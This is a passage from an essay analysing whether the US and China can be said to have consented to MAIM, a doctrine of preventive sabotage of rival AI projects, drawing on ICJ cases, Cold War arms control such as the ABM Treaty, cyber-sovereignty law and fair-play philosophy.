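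Thailand argued that it could not lose territory merely by failing to object. The International Court of Justice replied that the delivery of the maps had "called for some reaction, within a reasonable period". It quoted a Latin maxim that someone who stays silent seems to consent if he could and should have spoken. It also held that Thailand could not deny having accepted the frontier after enjoying its stability for fifty years while France and Cambodia relied on that acceptance. The Court ruled that the temple belonged to Cambodia, but the two countries went on disputing the land around it, as *Affirming Cambodia’s Sovereignty Over “Stones” That “Express” “Our Essence”* recounts.

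The case should encourage a defender of MAIM, because it shows that silence can bind a state on something as serious as territory even if nobody has formally asked for objections. But Siam was silent about a claim. France had told it, first on paper and then with a flag, that the temple was in Cambodia. Siam presumably also knew that the French army was strong enough to seize the temple, but no court would have concluded that Siam had given the temple away if it had merely said nothing about that army for fifty years.

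The leading states' silence about sabotage is hard to read as consent. The United States and China each know that the other could damage some of their data centres, but neither is known to have claimed a right to do so. Suppose instead that Beijing sent Washington a formal note claiming the right to disable any project in which AI systems design their successors without human oversight. If Washington thanked Beijing, asked for more copies and raised no objection for decades, an American protest after the first act of sabotage might come too late.

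### What decades of nuclear deterrence established

Nuclear deterrence is a closer precedent in one respect, because nuclear states have threatened one another openly. In 1994 the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law ever permitted the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The judges voted thirteen to one to answer, according to the United Nations' *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996). States opposed to the weapons argued that none had been used since 1945 because states recognized a prohibition. The nuclear powers replied that they had always reserved the right to use them and that the occasion to do so had fortunately not arisen.

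The International Court of Justice (1996) declined to pronounce on the policy of deterrence, though it noted that a number of states had practised it for decades. It found governments too divided over the years without nuclear weapons use to treat that record as evidence of *opinio juris*, the belief that a practice is a matter of law. It said that tension between a "nascent" *opinio juris* against the weapons and "still strong adherence to the practice of deterrence" hampered the emergence of a specific ban. But the judges also found unanimously that no rule specifically authorized the threat or use of nuclear weapons.

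So living with deterrence helped stop a legal prohibition from forming, but the Court did not treat it as consent by the states under threat. MAIM has a much weaker claim to acceptance, since it was first proposed only in 2025 and no government has made it official doctrine.

The judges also said that it is unlawful for a state to threaten force in circumstances where using it would be unlawful. A threat to bomb a data centre is therefore lawful only if the bombing itself would be lawful.

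Defenders of MAIM might find more support in the most contested part of the opinion. The International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996* (1996) reports that the judges held that the threat or use of nuclear weapons would generally violate the law of armed conflict. But they could not say whether it would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. They split seven to seven on this, and the president's casting vote decided it. A government that expected a rival's superintelligence to end its independence might argue that its survival was at stake, but it would still have to show that it was acting in self-defence.

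### Strikes on data centres

Physical strikes on data centres would almost certainly be unlawful. The UN Charter prohibits force between states, and the recognized exceptions are the target state's consent, Security Council authorization, and self-defence against an actual or imminent armed attack. No leading state has consented, and the United States and China could each veto a resolution authorizing a strike on its own projects.

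That leaves self-defence. *Attacking Big Data* (Lieber Institute, 2024), by the law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, examines what the United States could lawfully do to slow Chinese AI. It concludes that China's development of AI is "extremely unlikely" to amount to an imminent armed attack. That conclusion concerns AI research in general. A project on the verge of an intelligence recursion would be much more threatening, but it would still be a project to build something. Lubin's *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum* (2025) finds that international law does little to regulate peacetime preparations for war, including the development of military AI. If a state may lawfully develop a weapon, it is hard to describe the development as an attack.

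A cyber operation can also count as force. Many lawyers think that Stuxnet did, although Corn and Jensen note that no state has said so. An operation that physically wrecked a data centre might count as force too, and if so it would need the same justification as a missile strike. Any such attack could harm civilians, and the law of armed conflict restricts that harm even in a lawful war.

### Sabotage below the level of force

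The legal case for other covert cyber operations is much better. Corn and Jensen think that corrupting the data used to train Chinese systems would probably not be a use of force, in which case the saboteur would not need to plead self-defence. They find no rule that makes cyber sabotage unlawful in itself, but an operation might still break the rule against intervention, which bars a state from coercing another in matters the other is free to decide for itself. They think this depends on the saboteur's intent. If the United States corrupts data to dictate what China does, that may be coercion, whereas a carefully limited operation that only impedes research may break no rule.

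This is awkward for MAIM, because even its smallest disruptions are meant to change the rival's behaviour. A state that quietly slowed a rival's research for its own advantage, without trying to influence the rival's decisions, might be in a better legal position than one that did the same damage to deter a bid for dominance.

If the operation does break a rule, the saboteur needs a legal excuse. Article 22 allows a state to respond to a wrong that another state has done to it with countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts short of force. But Corn and Jensen think AI research is rarely such a wrong.

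Necessity under Article 25 looks more promising because it does not require the other state to have done anything wrong. It can excuse an act that is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. A distant peril can qualify if it is certain and inevitable, but not if the state merely fears it. The state is also not the sole judge of whether the peril exists.

The International Law Commission also excludes a plea of necessity if the state has contributed substantially to the danger. This would be a serious obstacle for the leading states, since each gives the others a reason to hurry and so helps to create the emergency it would cite as an excuse. Here the symmetry between them weakens the case for sabotage. A country with no frontier project would have a better claim to necessity than either the United States or China.

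### Whether sovereignty is itself a rule

Governments disagree about whether a state violates another's sovereignty just by entering its networks without permission. If it does, some of the sabotage that Corn and Jensen think lawful would be unlawful. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) reports that France and the African Union regard any unauthorized access as a violation. Japan and most Western states accept that sovereignty is a rule, but think an operation breaks it only if it causes physical damage or loss of function, or interferes with inherently governmental functions. Britain does not accept that sovereignty has yet become a separate rule in cyberspace, and relies on the rule against intervention. The United States has avoided committing itself.

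These positions give different answers about the same operation:

| View of sovereignty in cyberspace | Copying a model | Secretly corrupting its training data | Physically damaging the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any unauthorized access violates it | Violation | Violation | Violation |
| Only certain effects violate it | No violation | Disputed, at least until the damage shows | Violation |
| It is not yet a separate rule | Unlawful only if it breaks another rule | Unlawful only if it breaks another rule | Unlawful if it amounts to force or intervention |

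Kurosaki thinks that customary law is moving towards the strictest view, partly because powerful states now have AI models of their own to protect. But this is a forecast, and custom depends heavily on the practice of states that conduct many of these operations and have reasons to stay free to do so. The conflict between these interests is sharpest for the United States. If it accepts the strict rule, it would have legal grounds to complain when China steals a model, but its own intelligence agencies would break the rule whenever they entered Chinese networks.

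Governments' statements about AI so far do not suggest that they consent to sabotage. Twenty-four countries have signed the declaration of Pax Silica, an American initiative launched in December 2025, which commits them to protecting sensitive technologies from "undue access, influence, or control". Xi Jinping said in 2015 that no state should engage in or support cyber activities that undermine another's national security. Other governments widely accuse China of doing so, but a state that breaks a rule it endorses does not thereby consent to others breaking it. The International Law Commission requires a state's conduct to be unequivocal before others can infer even that it has waived a claim.

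### Practised and protested

Corn and Jensen compare cyber sabotage to espionage, which no general rule of international law has traditionally forbidden. States spy on one another and punish the spies they catch. In 2015 hackers stole the background-check records of more than 21 million people from the US Office of Personnel Management, and American officials suspected China. A former head of the CIA and the National Security Agency called the theft "honorable espionage work". He did not mean that the United States had consented to it. American prosecutors had indicted Chinese military officers for hacking the year before.

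China denied responsibility for the theft. Kurosaki points out that under the International Court of Justice's 1986 *Nicaragua* judgment, a state that breaks a customary rule weakens the rule only if it claims a right to act as it did. A government that secretly sabotages a rival's project and then denies doing so claims no such right. Its rival therefore has no claim of right to respond to, unlike Siam when it received the maps.

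The comparison with espionage also shows why an act can be lawful without the target's consent. Under Article 20, consent excuses an act that would otherwise be wrongful. If no rule forbids a particular act of sabotage, consent has nothing to excuse, and the target may have no legal complaint even though it never agreed. A baker cannot sue a rival for opening a shop across the street, but she never agreed to the shop and may still compete with it or campaign for a by-law against more bakeries. Similarly, a state whose project a rival has lawfully sabotaged may harden its data centres, expel the rival's diplomats and press for a rule that would make the next attack unlawful.

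## Whether states have accepted mutual vulnerability, in the Cold War and now

Step 3 of the consent argument is that the leading states live under the threat of sabotage without objecting to it or trying to escape it. MAIM is too recent to have much of a record, so its defenders look to the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union spent decades within range of each other's missiles.

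In Hendrycks and colleagues' brief account, the superpowers saw that missile defences could upset the balance that kept either from striking first, and they "responded by safeguarding mutual vulnerabilities, culminating in the 1972 ABM Treaty". They think states should reach similar understandings about leaving AI projects exposed. If this history is right, two rivals once agreed to keep a vulnerability that neither had originally chosen.

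### What the ABM Treaty gave up

President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in Moscow on 26 May 1972. Each country promised not to defend its national territory against long-range missiles. Each could keep two local defences of up to 100 interceptors each, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its defence of Moscow, while the United States chose a missile field in North Dakota and shut the site down in 1976.

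The Soviet Union had more than 1,500 land-based intercontinental missiles in 1972, so about seven in eight would have got past 200 interceptors even if no interceptor missed. In effect, the two governments had agreed to leave their populations exposed.

The Soviet government at first opposed limits on missile defence. At a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, tried to persuade Premier Alexei Kosygin that missile defences would only speed up the arms race. By McNamara's account, Kosygin replied angrily that defence was moral and attack immoral. In 1972 his government signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, giving up most of the defence he had argued for.

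The United States and the Soviet Union may have given up little by agreeing to limit missile defenses in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, since neither knew how to stop a large attack. Still, both governments accepted an explicit, written duty to stay vulnerable.

### From spy flights to an agreed right

The treaty also set out how each side could check the other's compliance, and the history of that provision is more encouraging for MAIM than the history of the ban on defences.

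In July 1955 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the superpowers open their skies to each other's reconnaissance aircraft. Nikita Khrushchev dismissed the idea as espionage. From 1956 American U-2 spy planes flew over the Soviet Union despite Soviet protests, until a Soviet missile brought one down on 1 May 1960. That August the United States recovered its first film from a reconnaissance satellite.

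The Soviet Union at first objected to the satellites, as it had objected to the planes. In June 1962 it proposed a UN declaration condemning the use of satellites to gather intelligence. But it had launched its first successful spy satellite that spring, and in the autumn of 1963 it dropped the demand. In 1964 Khrushchev told a visiting former senator, William Benton, that Soviet satellites were photographing American bases.

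About twelve years after the first satellite film, Article XII of the ABM Treaty protected the kind of reconnaissance that Moscow had denounced as spying. It entitled each party to verify the other's compliance by "national technical means", and each promised not to interfere with the other's means or deliberately hide from them. The negotiators understood the phrase to include satellites, although the United States did not publicly admit to photographing other countries from space until 1978.

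Satellite reconnaissance is about as good a precedent as a defender of MAIM could find. Moscow stopped objecting to American spy satellites once it had its own, which is how mutual vulnerability is supposed to work. But Moscow's toleration did not create a right to spy from orbit. Between 1963 and 1972 neither government had promised to leave the other's satellites alone, and the Soviet Union could have resumed its objections.

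The right also covered only observation. Article XII, the treaty's one provision on sabotage, forbade it, so a state that blinded the other's satellites would have broken the treaty. States that followed this precedent for AI would first tolerate spying on their projects and later agree to some form of inspection, but none would have consented to sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues do want inspections, and compare them to the Open Skies Treaty of 1992, which put a version of Eisenhower's idea into practice. The United States left that treaty in 2020 and Russia followed in 2021.

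AI projects are harder to monitor than missiles. Analysts could count silos and radars in satellite photographs, but Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe doubt that anything similar would work for AI. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, they place AI in an arms control "dead zone" because its civilian and military uses are deeply integrated and often identical. Verification would require prying into each state's military and economic secrets.

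### Whether the superpowers accepted it

Scholars have long disagreed about whether the superpowers came to accept their vulnerability. Raymond Garthoff, who served on the American delegation to the talks that produced the ABM Treaty, argued in 1978 that Soviet leaders had accepted mutual deterrence. When those talks opened in Helsinki in November 1969, the Soviet delegation told the Americans that a country attacked first could still strike back with crushing force, so starting a war would amount to suicide. In November 1985 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. They added that neither side would seek military superiority.

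The political scientists Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long take the opposite view in "The MAD Who Wasn't There" (2017). They use Soviet evidence to argue that leaders in Moscow never felt sure they could retaliate, and feared in the last years of the Cold War that the balance was moving against them. Green makes a similar case about the United States in *The Revolution That Failed* (2020). He argues that American officials thought better technology could change how vulnerable each side was, and that they used arms control partly to steer the competition towards areas where the United States was ahead.

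Much of what the two governments built supports Green and Long. The 1972 agreements did not limit the number of warheads a missile could carry, and the United States had begun deploying missiles with several independently aimed warheads in 1970. In 1983 Reagan launched the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme that he hoped would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". By then the Soviet Union was building a radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the ABM Treaty did not allow one. Its foreign minister admitted the violation in 1989.

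Part of the disagreement is about the word "accepted". Leaders on both sides mostly believed that they could not win a nuclear war, and they avoided one, but their governments never stopped looking for ways to escape mutual vulnerability. Mazarr grants that both superpowers toyed with first-strike weapons and plans for fighting a nuclear war, although he thinks that senior political leaders always recognized the futility of large-scale nuclear strikes. A state that is looking for an escape but has not found one is still deterred, but step 3 makes the stronger claim that states are not looking.

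A defender could answer that people often try to escape agreements they have really made. A tenant who signs a lease that bans dogs and then smuggles one in has still agreed to the ban, and the Krasnoyarsk radar was a violation only because the Soviet Union had signed the treaty. Attempts to escape therefore don't always disprove consent. But the tenant agreed to the ban by signing the lease, and living for years in a flat without a dog would not by itself have shown that he agreed to it.

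The end of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty showed that a state can be vulnerable without agreeing to be. On 13 December 2001 President George W. Bush gave Russia the six months' notice that the treaty required, and it lapsed on 13 June 2002. Bush argued that the Cold War was over and that the United States needed protection from terrorists and small hostile states. American cities were as exposed to a Russian attack after the treaty lapsed as before. If being exposed amounted to agreeing to remain so, the United States would still have been bound. Russia regretted the withdrawal but did not claim that the Americans had to remain defenceless, and worked instead on getting past their defences. *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous*, published by War on the Rocks, recounts that President Vladimir Putin announced new delivery systems in 2018 as a direct response.

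### Why the nuclear precedent points the other way

Mazarr objects that MAIM inverts the logic of the Cold War. Even if the superpowers had wholeheartedly accepted their nuclear vulnerability, they would have accepted something unlike MAIM.

Nuclear peace depended, in Mazarr's words, on "the inability of either side to launch a first strike", but MAIM depends on every state being ready to launch one. Mutual assured destruction exposes each side's people but keeps enough of its weapons safe to retaliate, while MAIM exposes the AI project that a state expects to be the source of its power.

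The ABM Treaty fits his description well. It allowed each country to defend a field of missile silos, and the United States did so. The superpowers accepted a threat to their cities while protecting the weapons they would use to retaliate. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend placing data centres far from cities and leaving them unfortified. This is much safer for the population, but governments would have to expose the kind of strategic asset that the superpowers took most care to protect.

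A closer Cold War equivalent to MAIM is the threat of a preventive attack on a rival's weapons programme. China faced this threat twice in the 1960s. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling the Chinese nuclear programme early in the decade. An American envoy sounded out Khrushchev about it in July 1963, without success, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. In August 1969, after fighting on the Sino-Soviet border, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react if Moscow attacked China's nuclear sites. China's leaders knew about such dangers, but they kept building weapons, moved important factories into remote mountains, and had the cities dig shelters. It would be very odd to say they had accepted a Soviet right to attack.

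Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the parallel with mutual assured destruction is "pedagogical", since MAIM was never meant to rest on retaliation. They base their case on features specific to AI. Nuclear deterrence has helped prevent nuclear war for generations, even though its assumptions have often been strained. In their view, MAIM only has to hold off destabilizing projects for some years, until states can build something easier to verify.

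This is a good answer to critics who think MAIM must fail because it lacks a second strike. But if the resemblance to nuclear deterrence is only a teaching aid, the Cold War is not evidence that states accept preventive sabotage, even though they lived with nuclear deterrence for decades. Hendrycks and Khoja offer a closer analogy in the American campaign against Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran has not accepted that campaign.

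### Washington, Beijing and nuclear vulnerability

The ABM Treaty was between the United States and the Soviet Union. The two countries that matter most in AI, the United States and China, have no comparable agreement about nuclear weapons. Washington has traditionally rejected Chinese requests to acknowledge that the two countries' nuclear forces leave them mutually vulnerable, according to the Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push*. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, came close to acknowledging this in August 2026, when he said at a conference in Omaha that both countries have nuclear weapons.

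The main obstacle to accepting mutual vulnerability is an American military goal called damage limitation, which means reducing the harm an enemy could do in retaliation, mostly by destroying its weapons before it can launch them. Zhao (2026), in *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, explains that the US government regards this as a sensible aim that its superior forces make possible, and denies that it is preparing to fight and win a nuclear war. To the Chinese government, the policy looks like exactly that preparation, while American strategists expect China to use its growing arsenal for coercion. Zhao writes that each government tends to see its own strategy as merely a response to the other's.

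Rough arithmetic shows how far the United States is from escaping its vulnerability. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that China has about 620 warheads, according to *Страх в Китай* ("Fear in China"), a Bulgarian news site's summary of reporting by The New York Times. Suppose that all of them could reach the United States, which is an exaggeration. If an American first strike destroyed a share *f* of them and missile defences stopped a share *d* of the rest, the number that landed would be

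620 × (1 − *f*) × (1 − *d*).

If *f* were 90% and *d* were 80%, about 12 warheads would land. To bring the number below one, the strike would have to destroy about 98% of the arsenal and the defences would have to stop 92% of what remained. If China had 1,000 warheads, as forecasters expect by about 2030, 20 would land at the original rates of 90% and 80%. American leaders would therefore have to assume that a nuclear war with China would destroy several American cities, whatever they said in public.

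States have not resigned themselves to mutual vulnerability. In January 2025 President Trump announced the Golden Dome, a plan for a layered missile defence of the whole country. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) treats it as one of several signs that nuclear states are investing in deterrence rather than cooperation. Unlike Bush's defences, which were meant to stop missiles from small hostile states, the Golden Dome is also meant to stop Russian and Chinese ones. The article in War on the Rocks argues that it has no prospect of doing so in the foreseeable future and will provoke both countries into building more missiles. The National Defense Strategy of January 2026 still lists it among the key capabilities for protecting the American homeland, according to a summary by the Center for Global Security Research (2026).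 Outside government, the Heritage Foundation (2026) has argued for a posture that "rejects mutual vulnerability" and combines such defences with the ability to hit back hard.

Some evidence points the other way. NBC News reported in August 2026 that a Pentagon review would give damage limitation less weight. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) argues that if the Pentagon dropped the goal entirely, the United States would have no plausible reason to enlarge its arsenal whenever China or Russia enlarged theirs. But the review is also expected to increase reliance on tactical nuclear weapons, so it might slow the arms race while leading to more planning for small nuclear wars. A formal Nuclear Posture Review would be an obvious place to acknowledge mutual vulnerability with China, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won’t Update Nuclear Posture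 Review* reports that Colby has ruled out a new one.

China wants the United States to acknowledge that the United States is vulnerable, and has spent a decade making Chinese forces less vulnerable. It has built about 320 missile silos and tested a long-range missile from a submarine. The Bulgarian summary describes a review of more than 100 studies by Chinese civilian and military researchers, some of whom fear that American AI could find and target China's missiles quickly enough to make a first strike look feasible. Chinese military institutes are also studying whether AI could help protect those missiles. Green and Long attribute the same worries to the Soviet Union, though about older technology.

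The nuclear record is a poor basis for treating silence about AI as consent. For decades the United States declined to acknowledge its obvious vulnerability to Chinese nuclear attack, because it did not want to concede that China was entitled to hold it vulnerable. It is unlikely to have silently made a much larger concession about its AI laboratories.

### What the two governments have said about AI

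Official American statements about AI sound more like a bid for dominance than a promise to forgo it. An executive order of 23 January 2025 made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". In its AI Action Plan that July, the White House called for data centres for military and intelligence use that could withstand attacks by the most capable states. Trump, quoted by Kluth, has summed up the competition as "Whoever wins AI wins". When the heads of three American AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026, he answered that only China would gain from it, according to Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible*.

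These statements may mean less than they appear to, because politicians use "dominance" for market share and good rankings as well as for the power to disarm other countries. War on the Rocks' *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* notes that the 2026 National Defense Strategy disclaims any wish to dominate or humiliate China, though it also calls for a "favorable balance of power" in Asia. But step 3 requires restraint, or at least silence, and the American government has been publicly promising to win.

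China is less boastful, but in 2017 its government set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It also objects when the United States interferes with that goal, even by means much milder than sabotage. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that the foreign and commerce ministries in Beijing both opposed the move. Their response gives little reason to expect that China would tolerate an attack on its laboratories.

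The two countries have begun to talk, however. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in September 2026, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except that the White House refers throughout to "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese State Council has "AI". The governments agreed to exchange views on AI, and the American wording does not mean that they have opened talks on superintelligence in the sense relevant to MAIM.

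Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the purpose in a speech on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the US and China to share good practice in testing advanced models, alert each other to serious incidents, and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also warned against illusions about their differences.

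Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". In the Chinese account, which was more general, Xi called on both countries to keep AI under human control. Even in Bessent's account, the agreement was about how each country would run its own forces. Bessent added that the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China.

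Putin joined them that day for the first summit of the three largest nuclear powers. Their joint statement, which Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) prints in full, has four short points and does not mention AI. It repeats Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 declaration that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, but leaves out their accompanying promise not to seek military superiority. The leaders also promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* found no deadline or negotiating format for it.

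A defender of MAIM might see the incident channel as an early step toward accepting mutual vulnerability. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, agreed in 1971 to warn each other of nuclear accidents, and signed the ABM Treaty in 1972. The incident channel resembles the first two steps, and perhaps the third will follow. It might also make silence more meaningful in future, because a government that suspected sabotage but never used a direct line to raise it would be harder to excuse than one with nowhere to complain. But in 1963, four years before McNamara's argument with Kosygin, nobody could have concluded from the hotline that the superpowers had agreed to leave their cities undefended.

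### Whether norms will adapt

To support their prediction that norms will come to tolerate sabotage, Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. The history of satellites supports their prediction, and so does the speed at which opinion has been changing. The Hindustan Times article describes a viral Chinese post, supposedly by an engineer at the AI company DeepSeek, which compares a superintelligence in the hands of the American company Anthropic to an atomic bomb in the hands of Hitler. One anonymous post is weak evidence, but if a large part of the Chinese public came to think this way, the Chinese government could easily justify sabotage to its citizens.

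This kind of adaptation would make people more willing to sabotage others, but consent requires them to accept being sabotaged themselves. Americans who grew more alarmed about superintelligence might applaud an operation against a Chinese laboratory and still be outraged by a Chinese operation against an American one. States already treat espionage this way, practising it themselves and punishing it when others do it. The norm would have adapted in the way Hendrycks and Khoja need only if American officials began to admit that a particular American project had given China good cause to sabotage it.

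The nuclear example is also less helpful than it looks, because opinion never fully adapted to mutual assured destruction. The strategist Donald Brennan popularized the acronym MAD to ridicule the idea. Reagan asked in 1983 whether it would be better to save lives than to avenge them, and the Golden Dome missile defence programme more recently reflects the same feeling. Governments adapted their behaviour because they had no choice, but many of the people in them still considered the arrangement intolerable.

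Closer study may not make experts more alarmed. James Fearon doubts that AI could disarm a careful nuclear power. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he points out that nobody could test such an attack under real conditions, and that the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and cut its systems off from outside networks. If experts came to agree with him, a rival's project would look less like a mortal threat, and sabotaging it would be harder to excuse. Karl Mueller warns in the same collection that a mistaken fear of being disarmed could still lead a state to attack. But a norm based on that mistake would not last long after people discovered the error.

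So far the United States and China have moved towards warning each other of incidents and keeping humans in charge of weapons. These steps are also an adaptation to strategic realities, and they give some support to Mazarr, who wants the two countries to begin with mutual reassurance. If such steps went far enough, they would give each government less reason to sabotage the other. Even if Hendrycks and Khoja turn out to be right in ten years' time, acceptance that came then would not legitimize sabotage carried out before it.

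### Which official acts would count

Some acts by states would show whether they accept mutual vulnerability better than predictions about opinion would. The ABM Treaty suggests what such an act would involve, since each government gave up the right to build a nationwide missile defense and its rival was entitled to rely on that commitment. Agreeing to hold talks requires no concession, so a state could do it while holding almost any attitude to sabotage.

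| Occasion | Would count as acceptance | Would count as refusal |
|---|---|---|
| A statement of policy | Declaring that rivals may disable the state's own projects beyond a stated point | Declaring that any attack on its data centres is a hostile act |
| A decision about protection | Promising a rival to leave a project exposed when the state could afford to protect it | Protecting or dispersing the project in order to defeat sabotage |
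| Sabotage traced to a rival | Conceding that the project had crossed a line and that the rival was entitled to act | Protesting, retaliating or prosecuting those responsible |

Neither the United States nor China is known to have done anything in the middle column of the table. The American plan for data centres that can withstand attack belongs at least partly in the right-hand column, although it concerns the use of finished systems on secret data more than the training of new ones. The table omits China's complaints about chip controls because a state could oppose economic restrictions and still accept sabotage as a consequence of a bid for dominance, although the complaints make that unlikely.

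A state might also halt a project after a rival warned it to. This would show that the threat had worked, but it would be evidence that the state accepted mutual vulnerability only if its government said the rival had been entitled to object. A government that had stopped only out of fear would be more likely to give another reason, such as a lack of funds.

Statements of fact are the hardest acts to classify. An American official might say publicly that China could disable America's largest AI projects and that the United States can do nothing about it for now. Supporters of MAIM would welcome this as recognition of the strategic situation, and it would confirm steps 1 and 2. But Colby's remark in Omaha that China has nuclear weapons was also a statement of fact. It 
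granted China no right to use them, and the Pentagon could keep looking for ways to shoot them down.

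## Whether a fair and useful practice can bind without consent

Neither Washington nor Beijing has done anything that counts as accepting MAIM, so a defender might appeal to benefit instead of consent. People are sometimes obliged to do their share in a useful arrangement they never agreed to, and the defender would argue that the leading states owe one another restraint for the same reason.

### Debts for benefits received

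Hart stated the general idea in a 1955 essay, "Are There Any Natural Rights?". When people limit their freedom by following the rules of a joint enterprise, they have a right to the same restraint from others who have benefited. In 1964 John Rawls developed this into a principle of fair play. In his later version, the principle binds people only if the arrangement is just and they have voluntarily accepted its benefits.

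In an example from Arneson (2011), the farmers in a valley have a scheme under which all of them take up arms when a sentry sees bandits coming. As long as almost everyone takes part, each farmer is much less likely to lose her life or possessions. A farmer who stays in bed during the fighting is still safer because her neighbours fight, and they can fairly ask her to take part.

Robert Nozick objected in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that nobody can obligate people by giving them things they did not ask for. He imagined that your neighbours set up a public address system and take turns running it for a day. You have sometimes opened your window and enjoyed the broadcasts, but Nozick denied that you must give up a day when your turn comes. A day of your time may be worth more to you than a year of the broadcasts, and even if the broadcasts are worth more, you never agreed to the exchange.

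Tosi's *The Possibility of a Fair Play Account of Legitimacy* (2015) sorts recent defenders of fair play by how they answer Nozick. Some think merely receiving a benefit can create an obligation. Others hold that people owe something only for benefits they have accepted, a view that *Fairness Obligations and Non Acceptance of Benefits* traces to Rawls and Nozick. The first answer is more plausible for the valley than for the loudspeakers, because every farmer needs protection from bandits and none can decline it.

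MAIM resembles the valley in this respect, since hardly any state wants a rival to dominate it. But on Hart's principle, only those who have restrained themselves can demand restraint from others. The United States and China have both said they aim to lead the world in AI. A state that has not built superintelligence because it lacks the chips or the know-how has not restrained itself, so on this principle it cannot demand restraint from others.

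The principle also applies only to joint enterprises. Simmons, in *Justification and Legitimacy*, complains that Hart did not explain what counts as one, or whether the principle binds everyone who benefits or only those who take part. Two rivals probing each other's networks seem much less like a joint enterprise than villagers who share a patrol.

Even if the leading states began to hold back for one another's sake, fair play would support a duty of restraint more readily than a right to sabotage. The neighbours may be entitled to the sleeping farmer's help or to compensation, but that would not by itself permit any of them to burn down her barn because he suspects she will sleep through the next alarm.

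### How a convention can change what people owe

The most developed theory of how a practice can give people permission to harm one another comes from the ethics of war. Revisionist philosophers, led by Jeff McMahan, hold that only the ordinary principles of self-defence can justify killing in war, so soldiers who fight for an unjust cause have no right to kill the soldiers who resist them. Benbaji and Statman, in *War by Agreement* (2019), defend the older view that soldiers on both sides have an equal right to kill each other, which they base on a contract between states.

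Their simplest example is about traffic. A driver meets a sudden danger and will die unless she swerves into the other lane, where she would kill an oncoming driver. On an ordinary road she has to stay in her lane. In the Sahara, where there are no lanes or rules, neither driver has a better claim to the ground, and each may try to save herself. The two cases differ only in a convention, but it determines whether she would be wrongfully killing the other driver. Benbaji and Statman conclude that people who follow a social rule can give up some of their rights in return for the benefits they expect from it. The rule has to meet three conditions:

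1. Mutual benefit: before anyone knows how things will turn out, each party can expect to do better under the rule than under other feasible arrangements.
2. Fairness: the rule does not create or entrench unjust inequalities. Slaves who promise obedience if their masters stop beating them may gain from the bargain, but it does not bind them.
3. Actuality: most members of the community follow the rule.

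This would repair step 4 of the consent argument by requiring much less than Simmons does. People can accept a rule without knowing its details or endorsing it, as long as they have a settled disposition to follow it.

A review of *War by Agreement* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* objects that Benbaji and Statman's idea of acceptance is too weak. They take it from Hart, who allowed that people may accept a rule out of habit or self-interest while thinking it morally objectionable. Most Chinese citizens presumably accept Xi Jinping as president in this sense, the reviewer argues, but that hardly entitles him to sign away their right to life. Benbaji and Statman also suggest that such a treaty binds citizens only if decent people would have entered it themselves. The reviewer replies that the leader's decision would then make no difference, and the theory would depend on hypothetical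 consent, which gives nobody a right to act.

### MAIM as an actual and fair practice

MAIM does not meet the condition of actuality. Drivers already keep to their lanes, but the leading states do not habitually hold back from bids for dominance or treat sabotage by a rival as permitted. The first state to sabotage a rival under MAIM would therefore be relying on a permission that did not yet exist. A defender can reply that every convention starts somewhere, but the first driver to keep to the right could not blame others for driving on the left.

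MAIM does better on fairness, at least between the leading states. The slaves' bargain is void because it arises from a gross injustice, whereas two states that can ruin each other's projects cannot dictate terms to each other. Benbaji (2013), in *Distributive Justice, Human Rights, and Territorial Integrity*, requires that an agreement between states neither result from unfair inequalities of power nor maintain them. MAIM could pass this test if both states were vulnerable enough to hold back. If only one were, MAIM would preserve the other's advantage.

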